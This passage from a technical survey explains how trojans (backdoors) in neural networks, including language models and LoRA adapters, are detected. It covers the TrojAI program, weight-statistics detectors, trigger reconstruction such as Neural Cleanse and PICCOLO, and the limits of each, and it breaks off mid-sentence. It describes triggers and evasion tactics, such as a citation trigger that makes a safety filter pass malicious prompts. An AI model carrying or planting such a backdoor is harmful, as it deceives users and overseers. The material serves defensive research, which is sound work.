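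The testers wanted more general detectors, because a buyer is unlikely to have a thousand labelled examples of models like the one on offer. Reese and colleagues write that the training set in some rounds contained only one clean and one trojaned model, to test whether a team could adjust a general detector with so little data. Their list of datasets includes only one training set of two models, for a round on repairing language models. From Round 9, NIST also required every detector to have a mode for retraining itself on a new set of models, so that other people could use it later.

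Cost probably mattered too, since producing many large models is expensive. Small test sets make the scores coarse. If six of the 12 test models in the 2024 round were trojaned, the ROC-AUC was based on only 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and one misordered pair would lower the score by almost 0.03.

The testers trained models from scratch where they could. Each model then started from different random weights, and two clean models could end up with very different weights. Fine-tuning many models from the same public original gives them similar weights. Detection from the weights is then much easier, because a detector that has both the original's weights θ₀ and the suspect model's weights θ can examine the difference θ − θ₀, which is small and includes whatever the attacker changed. Training from scratch was too expensive for the large language models, and the object-detection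 rounds also started from public models.

Reese and colleagues describe training from scratch as both harder for detectors and more realistic. Whether it is more realistic depends on the attacker. If the attacker has altered a well-known public model, a buyer who recognises the original can compare the two, which isn't possible when a model is trained from scratch. If a vendor has built the model privately, there may be no θ₀ to compare it with.

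### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

A separate academic contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, tested detectors differently. Its detection track ran from July to November 2022, with a reward of $50,000 (CodaLab, *Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2022). *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest's design and results.

The organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers, half of them trojaned, on four well-known datasets, one of handwritten digits, one of German traffic signs and two of small photographs. Each trigger was either a patch or a faint pattern over the whole picture. To make the trojans harder to find, the organisers inserted them by fine-tuning clean networks, penalised changes that made a network look unusual, and trained each network to ignore triggers that were only similar to its own.

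Contestants received 1,000 labelled networks for training, 1,000 unlabelled ones for validation and another 1,000 unlabelled ones for testing. They ran their detectors themselves and submitted only the predictions. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks*, they could submit five times a day during validation but only five times in total during testing. The rules also barred them from training extra networks, which would have favoured teams with more computing power. The organisers trusted contestants to follow this rule, but inspected the winners' code.

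For comparison, they ran three published detectors. Neural Cleanse and ABS search for a trigger, while MNTD learns to recognise trojaned networks from their outputs on specially chosen inputs.

| Detector | ROC-AUC, detection track | ROC-AUC, final round |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.9998 | 1.0000 |
| Third-best entry | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
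| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |

The final round used 1,000 new digit classifiers, some of them trojaned with one of the best methods from a parallel contest in hiding trojans. Two of the published detectors did no better than chance against that method, but two teams ranked every trojaned network as more suspicious than every clean one. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may still find trojans that existing detectors miss.

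The final round's results are more impressive, because the organisers provided no training networks for it and expected contestants to use their existing methods unchanged. In the detection track, contestants could learn from 1,000 networks that the organisers had made in the same way as the test networks. Most winners also used different methods for different datasets, and a buyer may not know which method suits a new model. Mazeika and colleagues say that current experiments do not show whether trojans are easy or hard to detect. All their networks were small image classifiers.

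### How much a leaderboard score can tell a buyer

TrojAI never gave teams the test models, so they could not memorise the answers, examine difficult models by hand or report only their best cases. This controlled for more than the 2022 challenge did. TrojAI's scores are therefore good evidence that a detector found something real in models it had not seen before.

The hidden models still came from the same testers as the published ones, usually with the same designs, training settings and types of trigger, so a detector could do well by learning how TrojAI's testers made trojans. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, which a real attacker would choose independently. The program also required trojans to work reliably, so it left out weaker ones, which may be enough for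 some attackers.

NIST's *Results* warns that the posted scores apply to the specific dataset and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

A test set in which half the models are trojaned is efficient because it gives testers plenty of examples of both kinds, but it is unlike a public repository, where trojans are presumably rare. Teams that adjusted their detectors' probabilities to such sets built in the assumption that 50% of models are trojaned, so those probabilities would be too high where most models are clean. ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of trojaned models, so a buyer cannot use it alone to predict how many alarms will be false. The original plan, as Route Fifty's *Identifying Trojans in AI* (2019) reported it, was to vary the rarity of trojans as the program grew harder, but about half the models in the final total were still trojaned.

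### Recommendations and lessons

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. They think no single safeguard is enough, and advise combining careful choice of data, checks on where a model came from, filtering while it runs, ordinary cybersecurity and monitoring for odd behaviour. They also call for more investment in research on defences. The advice is sensible, but the program did not test such a combination as a whole, so an organisation cannot use the program's results to work out how much protection each layer would add or which to pay for first.

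The program's technical lessons are better supported. The testers planted trojans in nearly every kind of model they tried. Detectors for one kind of model did not transfer easily to another, and teams had to do substantial new work each time the task changed. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains were less consistent on the holdout sets.

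Running other people's research software unattended took a lot of engineering, and large models made it harder to build varied test sets. The program attracted fewer outside participants than its managers had hoped, though researchers elsewhere used its public datasets. The managers also came to see detection alone as too limited, because discarding an expensive model is often impractical, so the final year included rounds on repairing models.

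The executive summary calls large language models "a security crisis" and says traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 194 language models, none with more than 9 billion parameters. The program did not test larger frontier models, models trained to reason at length, speech models, or language models that act as agents, like those that Hu and colleagues poisoned.

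## Can a model's weights reveal a trojan?

A model's weights can often reveal a trojan if the inspector already has dozens of similar models and knows which of them contain trojans. Weight analysis checks the statistics of the weights without running the model, so it is usually fast and does not require guessing the trigger. In several TrojAI rounds, it ranked trojaned models as more suspicious than clean ones almost perfectly. It did much worse when the models being tested differed from those whose status was already known.

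### Why a trojan should leave a trace

A trojan changes how a model responds to some inputs, so it must also change some of the weights. But ordinary training also produces different weights each time, so the inspector needs to find a difference caused by trojans rather than chance.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trojaned models have larger weights, as they might if a small trigger has to override strong evidence for the correct class. The test used image classifiers from a 2022 TrojAI round and measured size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The average norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that using them to detect trojans was no better than guessing. But a classifier given the norm of each block of weights separately correctly classified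 64% of the models it had not seen. The trojans had apparently changed how size was distributed across the network.

### One row that is too large

The simplest test looks only at the last layer of a classifier. This layer has one row of weights per class, and the score for class i is the inner product Wᵢ·z, where z is the list of features from the layer before. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, start from the way training changes a row. Each example adds

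η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

to row i. Here η is the step size, yᵢ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for all others, and ŷᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i. An example therefore adds a positive multiple of its features to the row for its own label and subtracts a multiple from every other row. If the features come from a ReLU activation they are never negative, so the additions raise the row's sum.

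An ordinary class receives these additions only from its own pictures. If a trigger works on any picture, the target class also receives them from poisoned pictures of every other class, which still have many of their original features. The target class's row should therefore end up with an unusually large sum. This argument is heuristic, because the subtractions also matter.

To decide whether the largest sum is suspicious, the researchers use Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample:

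Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose a classifier with ten classes has the row sums −2.1, −1.8, −1.5, −1.2, −0.9, −0.7, −0.4, −0.1, 0.3 and 3.9. The gap at the top is 3.6 and the full range is 6.0, so Q = 0.60. The tabulated cutoff for ten values at 90% confidence is 0.412, so the test flags the model and points to the class with 3.9 as the likely target. If that row had summed to 0.6 instead, Q would be 0.3/2.7, or 0.11, and the model would pass. (Fields and colleagues use row averages, which give the same Q because all the rows have the same length.)

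The test was run on 174 trojaned and 502 clean TrojAI classifiers. With a cutoff of 0.38, it missed 2% of the models with polygon triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. It did worse on models with image-filter triggers. For these, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% with 9% false alarms, but its table gives 16.3% at the same false-alarm rate. According to the table, getting the miss rate below 5% would mean flagging 44.6% of the clean models. The introduction's claim of 98% detection with under 4% false alarms therefore holds only for polygon triggers.

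The test also failed on a model that estimates people's ages, because the target row had started unusually low before the trojan raised it. In the example above, a class that starts at −2.1 and gains 2.2 ends at 0.1, in the middle of the others. A trigger that works on only one class of sign, like some of TrojAI's, should also be harder to find this way, because the target row gains features from one other class instead of all of them.

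Unlike the methods below, this test can run without labelled models, using only Dixon's table. In practice, labelled models still help because the natural spread of row sums varies with architecture and dataset. Fields and colleagues chose their cutoffs of 0.38 and 0.3 by looking at the TrojAI results.

### Statistics from every layer

TrojAI's team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) looked at the whole network. They treated each layer's weights as a matrix A and computed a long list of statistics, from the mean and the maximum to several norms. They also computed the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. From these comes the stable rank:

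stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It is roughly the number of directions that matter. A matrix with singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 4, while one with 3, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 12/9, or about 1.3. If a trojan adds one strong direction to a layer, the stable rank should fall.

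The team then trained an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, on the statistics of models that the testers had labelled clean or trojaned. The classifier learns which combinations of statistics occur with a trojan, so nobody has to know in advance what trace a trojan leaves. But it can also learn an accidental difference between the clean and trojaned models.

### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

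Huster and colleagues skipped the summary statistics and asked whether a linear classifier could separate clean from trojaned models using the weights directly. A model may have hundreds of millions of weights, so most of the method consists of preparing and selecting them:

1. If all the models come from the same public original, subtract its weights from each model's.
2. Divide each tensor, or block of weights, by its standard deviation.
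3. Train a small classifier on each tensor separately, and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best on models left out of the training.
4. Compute the ROC-AUC that each remaining weight achieves on its own, and keep the 1,000 weights furthest from 0.5.
5. Fit a logistic regression to those weights, which turns a weighted sum of them into a probability.

Subtracting the original's weights helps when combined with the second step, dividing the differences by their standard deviation. Subtraction alone would not affect whether a linear classifier can separate the groups, because it moves every model by the same amount. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same original, but one trains for longer and moves every weight twice as far. The division removes that factor of two and leaves only the pattern of the changes. Without the subtraction, the original's weights dominate the standard deviation,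 and the division has very little effect.

Selecting a few weights out of millions also risks choosing some that correlate with trojans only by chance. With 25 clean and 25 trojaned models, a weight that has nothing to do with the trojan has about a 0.25% chance of an ROC-AUC above 0.75 or below 0.25. Among 10 million such weights, about 25,000 would appear informative by chance. Using more models reduces this problem, and Huster and colleagues found that they generally needed about 50 for training. In a round with three language tasks and three architectures, they had only about 23 per combination, and many of their detectors did poorly. After they added models from the published test set, all nine detectors reached at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77.

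### Results in the TrojAI rounds

The table shows the ROC-AUC of both methods on the TrojAI leaderboards. A dash means the teams do not report a result. The linear method's figures are for the standard version described above.

| Models in the round | ICSI's statistics | Linear method |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, August 2022 | – | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | – | 0.99 |
| PDF malware classifiers | 0.99 | – |
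| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Agents, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Question-answering models | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Agents, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Malware classifiers, second round | 0.99 | – |
| Malware classifiers, third round | 0.72 | – |

The two rounds with object detectors show that a high score can drop sharply. In the February 2023 round, the test models had a different distribution and different triggers from the training models, and the linear method fell from 0.96 to 0.52, barely above chance. The best entry in that round scored 0.93 by searching for the trigger itself. In the third malware round, ICSI's detector had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 from answering 0.5 every time, so it must have given high probabilities to wrong answers for some models.

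The choice of statistics also matters. On the PDF classifiers, SRI scored only 0.67 with histograms of weights and singular values, and 0.80 with a network that learned its own features from the raw weights. Both detectors treated a model's layers as interchangeable, so they could not learn that a value was normal in one layer and odd in another. SRI suggests that this may have lowered their scores.

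Mazeika and colleagues report that the winner of the detection track in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge also used weight analysis, computing simple summary statistics for each layer and training small regression models on them. In the final round, one of the two perfect scores came from a classifier that worked directly on the weights.

### Neurons have no fixed order

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. When training starts from random weights, neuron 5 in one model may do what neuron 80 does in another. A linear classifier that compares the same position in both models is then comparing unrelated weights.

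Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest. Suppose one model has a neuron with weights 0.9 and 0.1 followed by one with 0.2 and 0.4, and another model has the same two neurons in the opposite order. After sorting, both tensors become 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9. Position 1,000 in a sorted tensor holds the thousandth smallest weight in every model, so it can be compared across models.

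They measured the effect of sorting on models from the 2022 challenge, which started from random weights, and on TrojAI image classifiers, which started from public pre-trained models:

| Models | Starting weights | ROC-AUC, unsorted | ROC-AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), ResNet | random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
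| Small photographs (CIFAR-100), ResNet | random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| German traffic signs, transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI images, MobileNet | pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI images, ResNet | pre-trained | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI images, transformer | pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting lowered the detection scores for the pre-trained models because fine-tuning mostly leaves each neuron in its original role. The weight at position 1,000, for example, already has the same role in every model, and sorting discards that information. However, the sorted version still scored 0.99 on the leaderboard for the same round of image classifiers, so the drop may depend on how many models the detector has to learn from. The drop was clearer for question answering, where sorting lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81.

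The unsorted method can still work on models that started from random weights. It scored 1.0 on the CIFAR-100 models and 1.00 in the first round with agents, and both kinds of model started that way. An inspector could try the sorted and unsorted versions on labelled models and keep the better one.

Sorting also helped a detector find trojans with an unfamiliar trigger. The team trained 400 small classifiers of clothing pictures, some with a chequered pattern as the trigger and some with a faint watermark. When a detector was trained on one kind of trigger and tested on the other, its ROC-AUC was 0.83 to 1.0 with sorting and 0.45 to 0.63 without. All these models came from the same researchers and dataset, so the change was milder than the one in the February 2023 round.

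### Comparing a model with its source

Trojans are easier to detect when models are fine-tuned from the same source model, because corresponding neurons stay in the same positions and the detector can subtract the source model's weights. In Huster and colleagues' tests, this subtraction raised the ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 for the August 2022 object detectors and from 0.90 to 0.97 for question answering. For the image classifiers, it rose only from 0.97 to 0.99.

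Since most developers start from a public model, many buyers could subtract its weights from those of the vendor's model, but this comparison works only if the public model is clean. If the trojan was already in a public encoder that the vendor froze, the weights that hold it are identical in both models and cancel out. The comparison can show only what the vendor changed, so the public model needs its own inspection.

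### Scanning adapters

Many people now customise language models by sharing an adapter instead of a whole model. In the most common kind, LoRA, the original weight matrix W stays fixed and the adapter adds a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter's matrices A and B might together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The adapter file contains exactly what its maker changed, so an inspector does not need to subtract a source model.

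Trained detectors have done very well at spotting trojans in adapters. *PEFTGuard* (2024) reports 98.3% to 100% accuracy on adapters for Llama-2-7B, across several ways of planting the trojan.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use a much smaller set of features. They take the change BA for each of the four weight matrices in one attention layer and compute five statistics:

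- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

A logistic regression on these 20 numbers correctly classified all 100 test adapters for each of three families of language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

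The researchers trained a separate detector for each family on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters. The trojaned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger (a rare token and the phrase "Important update:") and the same range of poisoning rates as the training ones, so the result shows that the detector recognises new copies of known attacks. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean thousands of false alarms in a repository with 100,000 adapters.

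Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found an even simpler signal. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, into a filter for malicious prompts, and the trojan made the filter let through prompts that began with a certain technical citation. For each adapter, Lelle computed the norm of its change to each of 196 matrices, adjusted for matrix size, and took the standard deviation of these norms. The standard deviation was higher in all 30 trojaned adapters than in any of the four clean ones.

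Such a complete separation between 30 trojaned adapters and four clean ones is very unlikely to be luck, but the cutoff is less reliable. Lelle set it at the highest value among the four clean adapters, so a fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it and causing a false alarm.

These two studies seem to disagree about what trace a trojan leaves in the weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that norms were weak signals on their own and that trojans concentrated the change in a few directions. Lelle found that norms were the best signals and calls the idea of concentration "decisively rejected", which is too strong because one of Lelle's own measures of concentration, the entropy of the singular values in the feed-forward layers, had an ROC-AUC of 0.92. The disagreement over norms may come from the clean adapters. Lelle's all did the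 same task, while the other team's covered eight datasets, from coding to film reviews, and adapters for different tasks probably differ in norm even without trojans.

### Why larger models are harder

ICSI's team held the dataset and the type of trigger fixed and found that detection became less accurate as models grew, possibly because a larger model can spread the trojan across more weights, with a smaller change to each. For example, if every feature equals 1, a trigger that has to raise a score by 10 could rely on changes of 0.1 to 100 weights or 0.001 to 10,000 weights. The smaller changes are harder to distinguish from the ordinary variation between models.

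Huster and colleagues warn that the models differed in more than size. Larger models give the detector more features, so it needs more labelled models to learn from, and some designs seem to show trojans more clearly than others. Spare capacity may be what matters, rather than size itself. In the question-answering task, the detector did better on two smaller language models than on the larger RoBERTa. The team suggests using models no bigger than the task needs, which would leave less room to hide a trojan. That advice is hard to follow for anyone who starts from a large general-purpose model.

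Lelle repeated the adapter experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, with four clean and 19 trojaned adapters. The statistic that had separated the smaller adapters perfectly fell to an ROC-AUC of 0.645, and none of the 18 other statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. The trojan had shifted the original statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one. In the larger model, the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data, mattered more than the amount of poison.

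The larger model was also easier to poison. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 96%, compared with 31% for the smaller model. Still, *PEFTGuard*'s results on another model of about the same size suggest that a detector trained on many labelled adapters may find trojans that individual statistics miss.

### Learning from a model's answers

Some detectors learn from labelled models in the same way but use the models' outputs instead of their weights. Mazeika and colleagues describe two well-known examples, Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) and Universal Litmus Patterns. The inspector feeds k chosen inputs, called queries, into a model f and joins the outputs into one list:

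r(f) = [f(q₁), f(q₂), …, f(q_k)]

A small classifier then predicts from this list whether the model contains a trojan. Training adjusts the classifier and the queries together, so the queries become the patterns that best distinguish the clean models in the collection from the trojaned ones. They do not need to look like real pictures or contain the actual trigger.

This approach needs only the suspect model's outputs, so it could work when a vendor does not share the weights. It also avoids the problem of neuron order, since rearranging hidden neurons does not change the outputs. But like weight analysis, it needs a collection of labelled models, and in the 2022 challenge MNTD ranked models far less accurately than the winner's layer statistics did.

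### What a buyer would need

Detecting a trojan from a model's weights mainly requires a set of labelled models that resemble the suspect one. Huster and colleagues had to train a separate detector for each architecture because their method needs tensors of the same size. Lelle found that a cutoff can fail even on adapters that differ only in rank (the number of rows in A). The cutoff set on rank-16 adapters missed every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The statistic that worked best in the Qwen experiment scored only 0.56 on a small Llama model, although several others perfectly separated the trojaned adapters from the clean ones among the six tested.

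A buyer could realistically train the labelled models for adapters, since each of Lelle's took only 200 training steps, but training 50 versions of a large language model from scratch would cost far too much. The buyer would also have to guess the attacker's triggers and training settings, and the February 2023 round shows what can happen when the guess is wrong.

Even when the detector correctly flags a trojan, it returns a probability without a trigger, so the buyer cannot demonstrate the fault to the vendor or filter the trigger out of incoming data. The final-layer test at least identifies a suspected target class. Large weight changes also don't reliably show how the trojan works. In Lelle's smaller model, the trojan enlarged one group of feed-forward matrices the most, but replacing the outputs of a different group, in four middle-to-late layers, with those of a clean adapter did more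 to disable it, cutting the ASR from 73% to 3%.

One of TrojAI's teams therefore proposes screening models with weight analysis first, then searching for a trigger in the ones it flags. Weight analysis can screen many models quickly. Most of ICSI's detectors took between nine minutes and an hour to check all the models in a round. The exception was the February 2023 round, where computing singular values for many large tensors took 34 hours.

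## Can a detector reconstruct the trigger?

A detector can often reconstruct a working trigger, especially if the attacker used a small patch that works on any picture. In this method, called trigger inversion, the inspector searches for a small change that makes the model give the same answer when applied to almost any input. Unlike weight analysis, this gives a buyer a reconstructed trigger to show the vendor. The main drawback is computing time, because the inspector has to run the model many times during the search.

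### The smallest patch that changes every answer

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Neural Cleanse* that a trojan gives the model a shortcut. Making a clean model misclassify every other sign as a speed-limit sign would require changing a large part of each picture, whereas a yellow square is enough in a trojaned model. The smallest change that moves every picture into the target class therefore can't be larger than the trigger, while the smallest change for any other class should be much larger.

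To find that change for a class t, the inspector looks for a mask m and a pattern Δ that minimise

average of ℓ(t, f(A(x))) over the pictures x in X + λ·‖m‖₁

where A adds the candidate trigger to a picture, pixel by pixel:

A(x)ᵢⱼ = (1 − mᵢⱼ)·xᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ·Δᵢⱼ

The symbols have these meanings:

- X is a set of clean pictures, and xᵢⱼ is the colour of the pixel in row i and column j of picture x.
- Δ is a full-size picture of candidate trigger colours.
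- m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 0 the pixel keeps its colour, and at 1 the pattern replaces it completely.
- f is the suspect model, and ℓ is the classification loss, which is small when the model gives class t a high probability.
- ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the numbers in the mask, so a mask that fully replaces 16 pixels has size 16.
- λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask.

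The search keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the mask and the pattern. This is possible because mask values can change gradually between 0 and 1. During the search, the program keeps adjusting λ so that the candidate trigger works on more than 99% of the clean pictures.

### Ten masks, one of them far too small

The inspector repeats the search for every class. This produces a mask for each class even if the model is clean, so the inspector must decide whether the smallest mask is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse does this with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the mask sizes from their median.

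Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives masks of these sizes:

14, 60, 66, 71, 73, 75, 77, 80, 84, 90

1. The median is halfway between 73 and 75, which is 74.
2. The distances from 74 are 60, 14, 8, 3, 1, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 16.
3. The median of these distances is halfway between 6 and 8, so the MAD is 7.
4. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 10.4. For data that follow a bell curve, this factor makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation.
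5. Dividing each distance by 10.4 gives the anomaly index. It is 5.8 for the mask of size 14 and 1.3 for the mask of size 60.

Neural Cleanse flags any class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2, so it flags the first class as the likely target. An index based on the mean and standard deviation would be only 2.7 for that class, because the outlier itself lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

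The cutoff of 2 is fairly low for a model with many classes. If the values follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of them lie that far below the middle, so a clean model with ten classes would have about a one-in-five chance of at least one class being flagged by mistake.

### The reconstructed trigger may not be the original

All six trojaned models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3 for at least one class, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method flagged the true target class each time, but in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes it also flagged 23 other classes.

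The researchers compared the sizes of the original and reconstructed triggers:

| Model | Original trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces from YouTube | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, which learned a white square from poisoned data, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the original. In the last two, the attackers had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons strongly, and the search found much smaller patterns elsewhere in the picture that had nearly the same effect. A detector can therefore correctly identify a trojaned model without recovering the attacker's trigger.

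The researchers tried to repair models by deleting the neurons that responded most to the reconstructed trigger. In the face recogniser with the square trigger, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A buyer who tested the repair with only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the model was nearly safe.

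Retraining worked better. The researchers added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the pictures in a small training sample, kept the correct labels, and trained each model for one pass through the data. The ASR of the original trigger fell from above 97% to at most 6.7% in all six models, and the largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.6 percentage points. Training on clean pictures alone left the ASR above 93% in the four models with white-square triggers. A developer can therefore use even an approximate trigger to train a model against the trojan.

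### Searching fewer classes

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class for the YouTube face recogniser, or 5.2 hours in all. For the largest face recognisers, with 2,622 classes, a full search could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped the search for each class early, then completed it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and 100 random classes. This cut the time for the YouTube model to 1.3 hours.

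Early stopping can discard the true target, though. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI model in which the target's mask stayed larger than many others until the fifth round of the search. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University's team, handles such cases by searching one class at a time and repeatedly choosing which to continue. It favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, but the choice is partly random, so a class whose mask is large at first can still be chosen later. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS.

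ABS (artificial brain stimulation) starts from the neurons instead of the classes. It changes the activation of individual neurons and looks for any that switch the output to one class. It then searches for an input pattern that activates those neurons. This makes the search more targeted, but a large model has many neurons to test.

Object detectors are harder still, because one picture can contain many objects and the detector proposes many boxes. The inspector must guess which class of object the trojan affects, which class the model will mistake it for, and which boxes matter. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in TrojAI's first object-detection round, where the limit was ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds. It first selects likely pairs of classes, then focuses on the boxes whose scores for the target class are rising. It also restricts the candidate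 trigger to a polygon, which suits physical stickers but not image filters.

### Triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse finds a trojan only if the target's mask is unusually small. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on traffic-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and detection failed once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. When a model has more classes, getting it to classify every picture as an uninfected class tends to require a larger mask, so the mask for a large trigger can still be unusually small by comparison.

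People easily notice a patch that covers a third of a picture, but a sepia filter used as a trigger looks innocent. Wang, Mei and colleagues argue in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that earlier methods fail on triggers like the filter because they assume a fixed pattern in the picture. Their method, FeatureRE, also searches for the trigger among the model's features.

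FeatureRE relies on the observation that clean pictures produce widely varying features in a trojaned model, while the trigger fixes certain combinations of features at nearly the same value, whatever else the picture shows. Geometrically, the features of triggered pictures lie on a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat sheet in a space with many dimensions. FeatureRE looks for a transformation of the picture that moves its features onto such a hyperplane and produces the target label, while limiting the change to the picture itself. Reese and colleagues report 93% detection accuracy in tests that included both patches and a subtle warping of the whole picture.

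UNICORN, another of the program's methods, generalises the idea of a mask. It learns a transformation from pixels into another description of the picture, such as its frequencies, and searches for a trigger there. Across eight kinds of attack, its reconstructed triggers had an average ASR of 95.6% on trojaned models. This figure does not measure how often UNICORN would wrongly flag a clean model.

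Some triggers have two parts. A model that answers questions about pictures might misbehave only when a patch appears in the picture and a certain word appears in the question, so a search of either input alone would fail. SRI's TIJO searches both inputs at once. On a collection of such models, it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.6 to 0.92.

### Searching for words

A search in text faces a different obstacle because words, unlike pixel colors, can't be changed gradually. There is nothing halfway between "mercury" and "table", so the search has no gradient to follow from one to the other.

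Purdue's PICCOLO gets around this by inserting an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The model then receives a weighted average:

input = Σ p(w)·e(w)

Here e(w) is the list of numbers that represents word w inside the model, and p(w) is the probability of w. If one word has probability 1, the model behaves exactly as it would with that word. Because probabilities can also take values between 0 and 1, the search can adjust them gradually, raising those of words that push the answer towards the target.

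The search may end with a mixture that matches no real word, and the exact phrase is hard to guess when its length is unknown. PICCOLO therefore takes the most probable words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, it reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9, and it ranked first in TrojAI's April and May 2021 rounds.

DBS, a related method, pushes the mixture towards a single word by calculating the probabilities as

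p(w) = exp(v(w)/T) / Σ exp(v(u)/T)

where v(w) is an adjustable score for word w, the sum runs over all words u in the vocabulary, and T is called the temperature. With only two words, scored 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. A temperature of 0.1 gives more than 99.99% to the first. Starting at a low temperature would make the search get stuck on a poor word, so DBS starts high and lowers the temperature as it narrows the options. Retraining with its reconstructed triggers cut the average ASR from 98.7% to 5.8%.

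Both methods assume that particular words switch on the trojan. If the trigger is a topic or a style of writing, there may be no such words to find.

### Scanning an encoder before it has a task

All the searches above need a target answer, but a pre-trained encoder outputs features rather than classes. Scanning encoders is still worthwhile because a trojan in a frozen encoder carries over to the systems built on it, and developers usually keep CLIP frozen when they use it in search systems or larger models, according to *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026).

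An inspector could build a classifier on the encoder and scan that. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried this with an encoder whose trigger imitated a picture of the digit one from a set of house numbers. They trained classifiers for three tasks and scanned each with both older methods:

| Later task | Neural Cleanse index (cutoff 2) | ABS score (cutoff 0.88) |
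|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| Ten kinds of object | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| German traffic signs | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both methods detected the trojan only when the task included the attacker's target, so a buyer would have to guess that task among all the possible ones. MNTD, described earlier, learns from labelled encoders instead, but it would need 2,048 trojaned encoders and 2,048 clean ones. Producing the trojaned ones alone, one after another at 48 hours each, would take 11 years.

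Feng and colleagues therefore designed DECREE, a search that needs no target. It looks for a trigger that makes the encoder's features similar for all pictures. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), an earlier method for classifiers looked for a trigger that made the model's predictions similar instead, so the computation it needed did not depend on the number of classes.

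The researchers measured similarity with the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. On a clean encoder, adding the trigger to random pictures raised their average similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. On a trojaned encoder, it rose from 0.24 to 0.99. DECREE searches for the mask and pattern that

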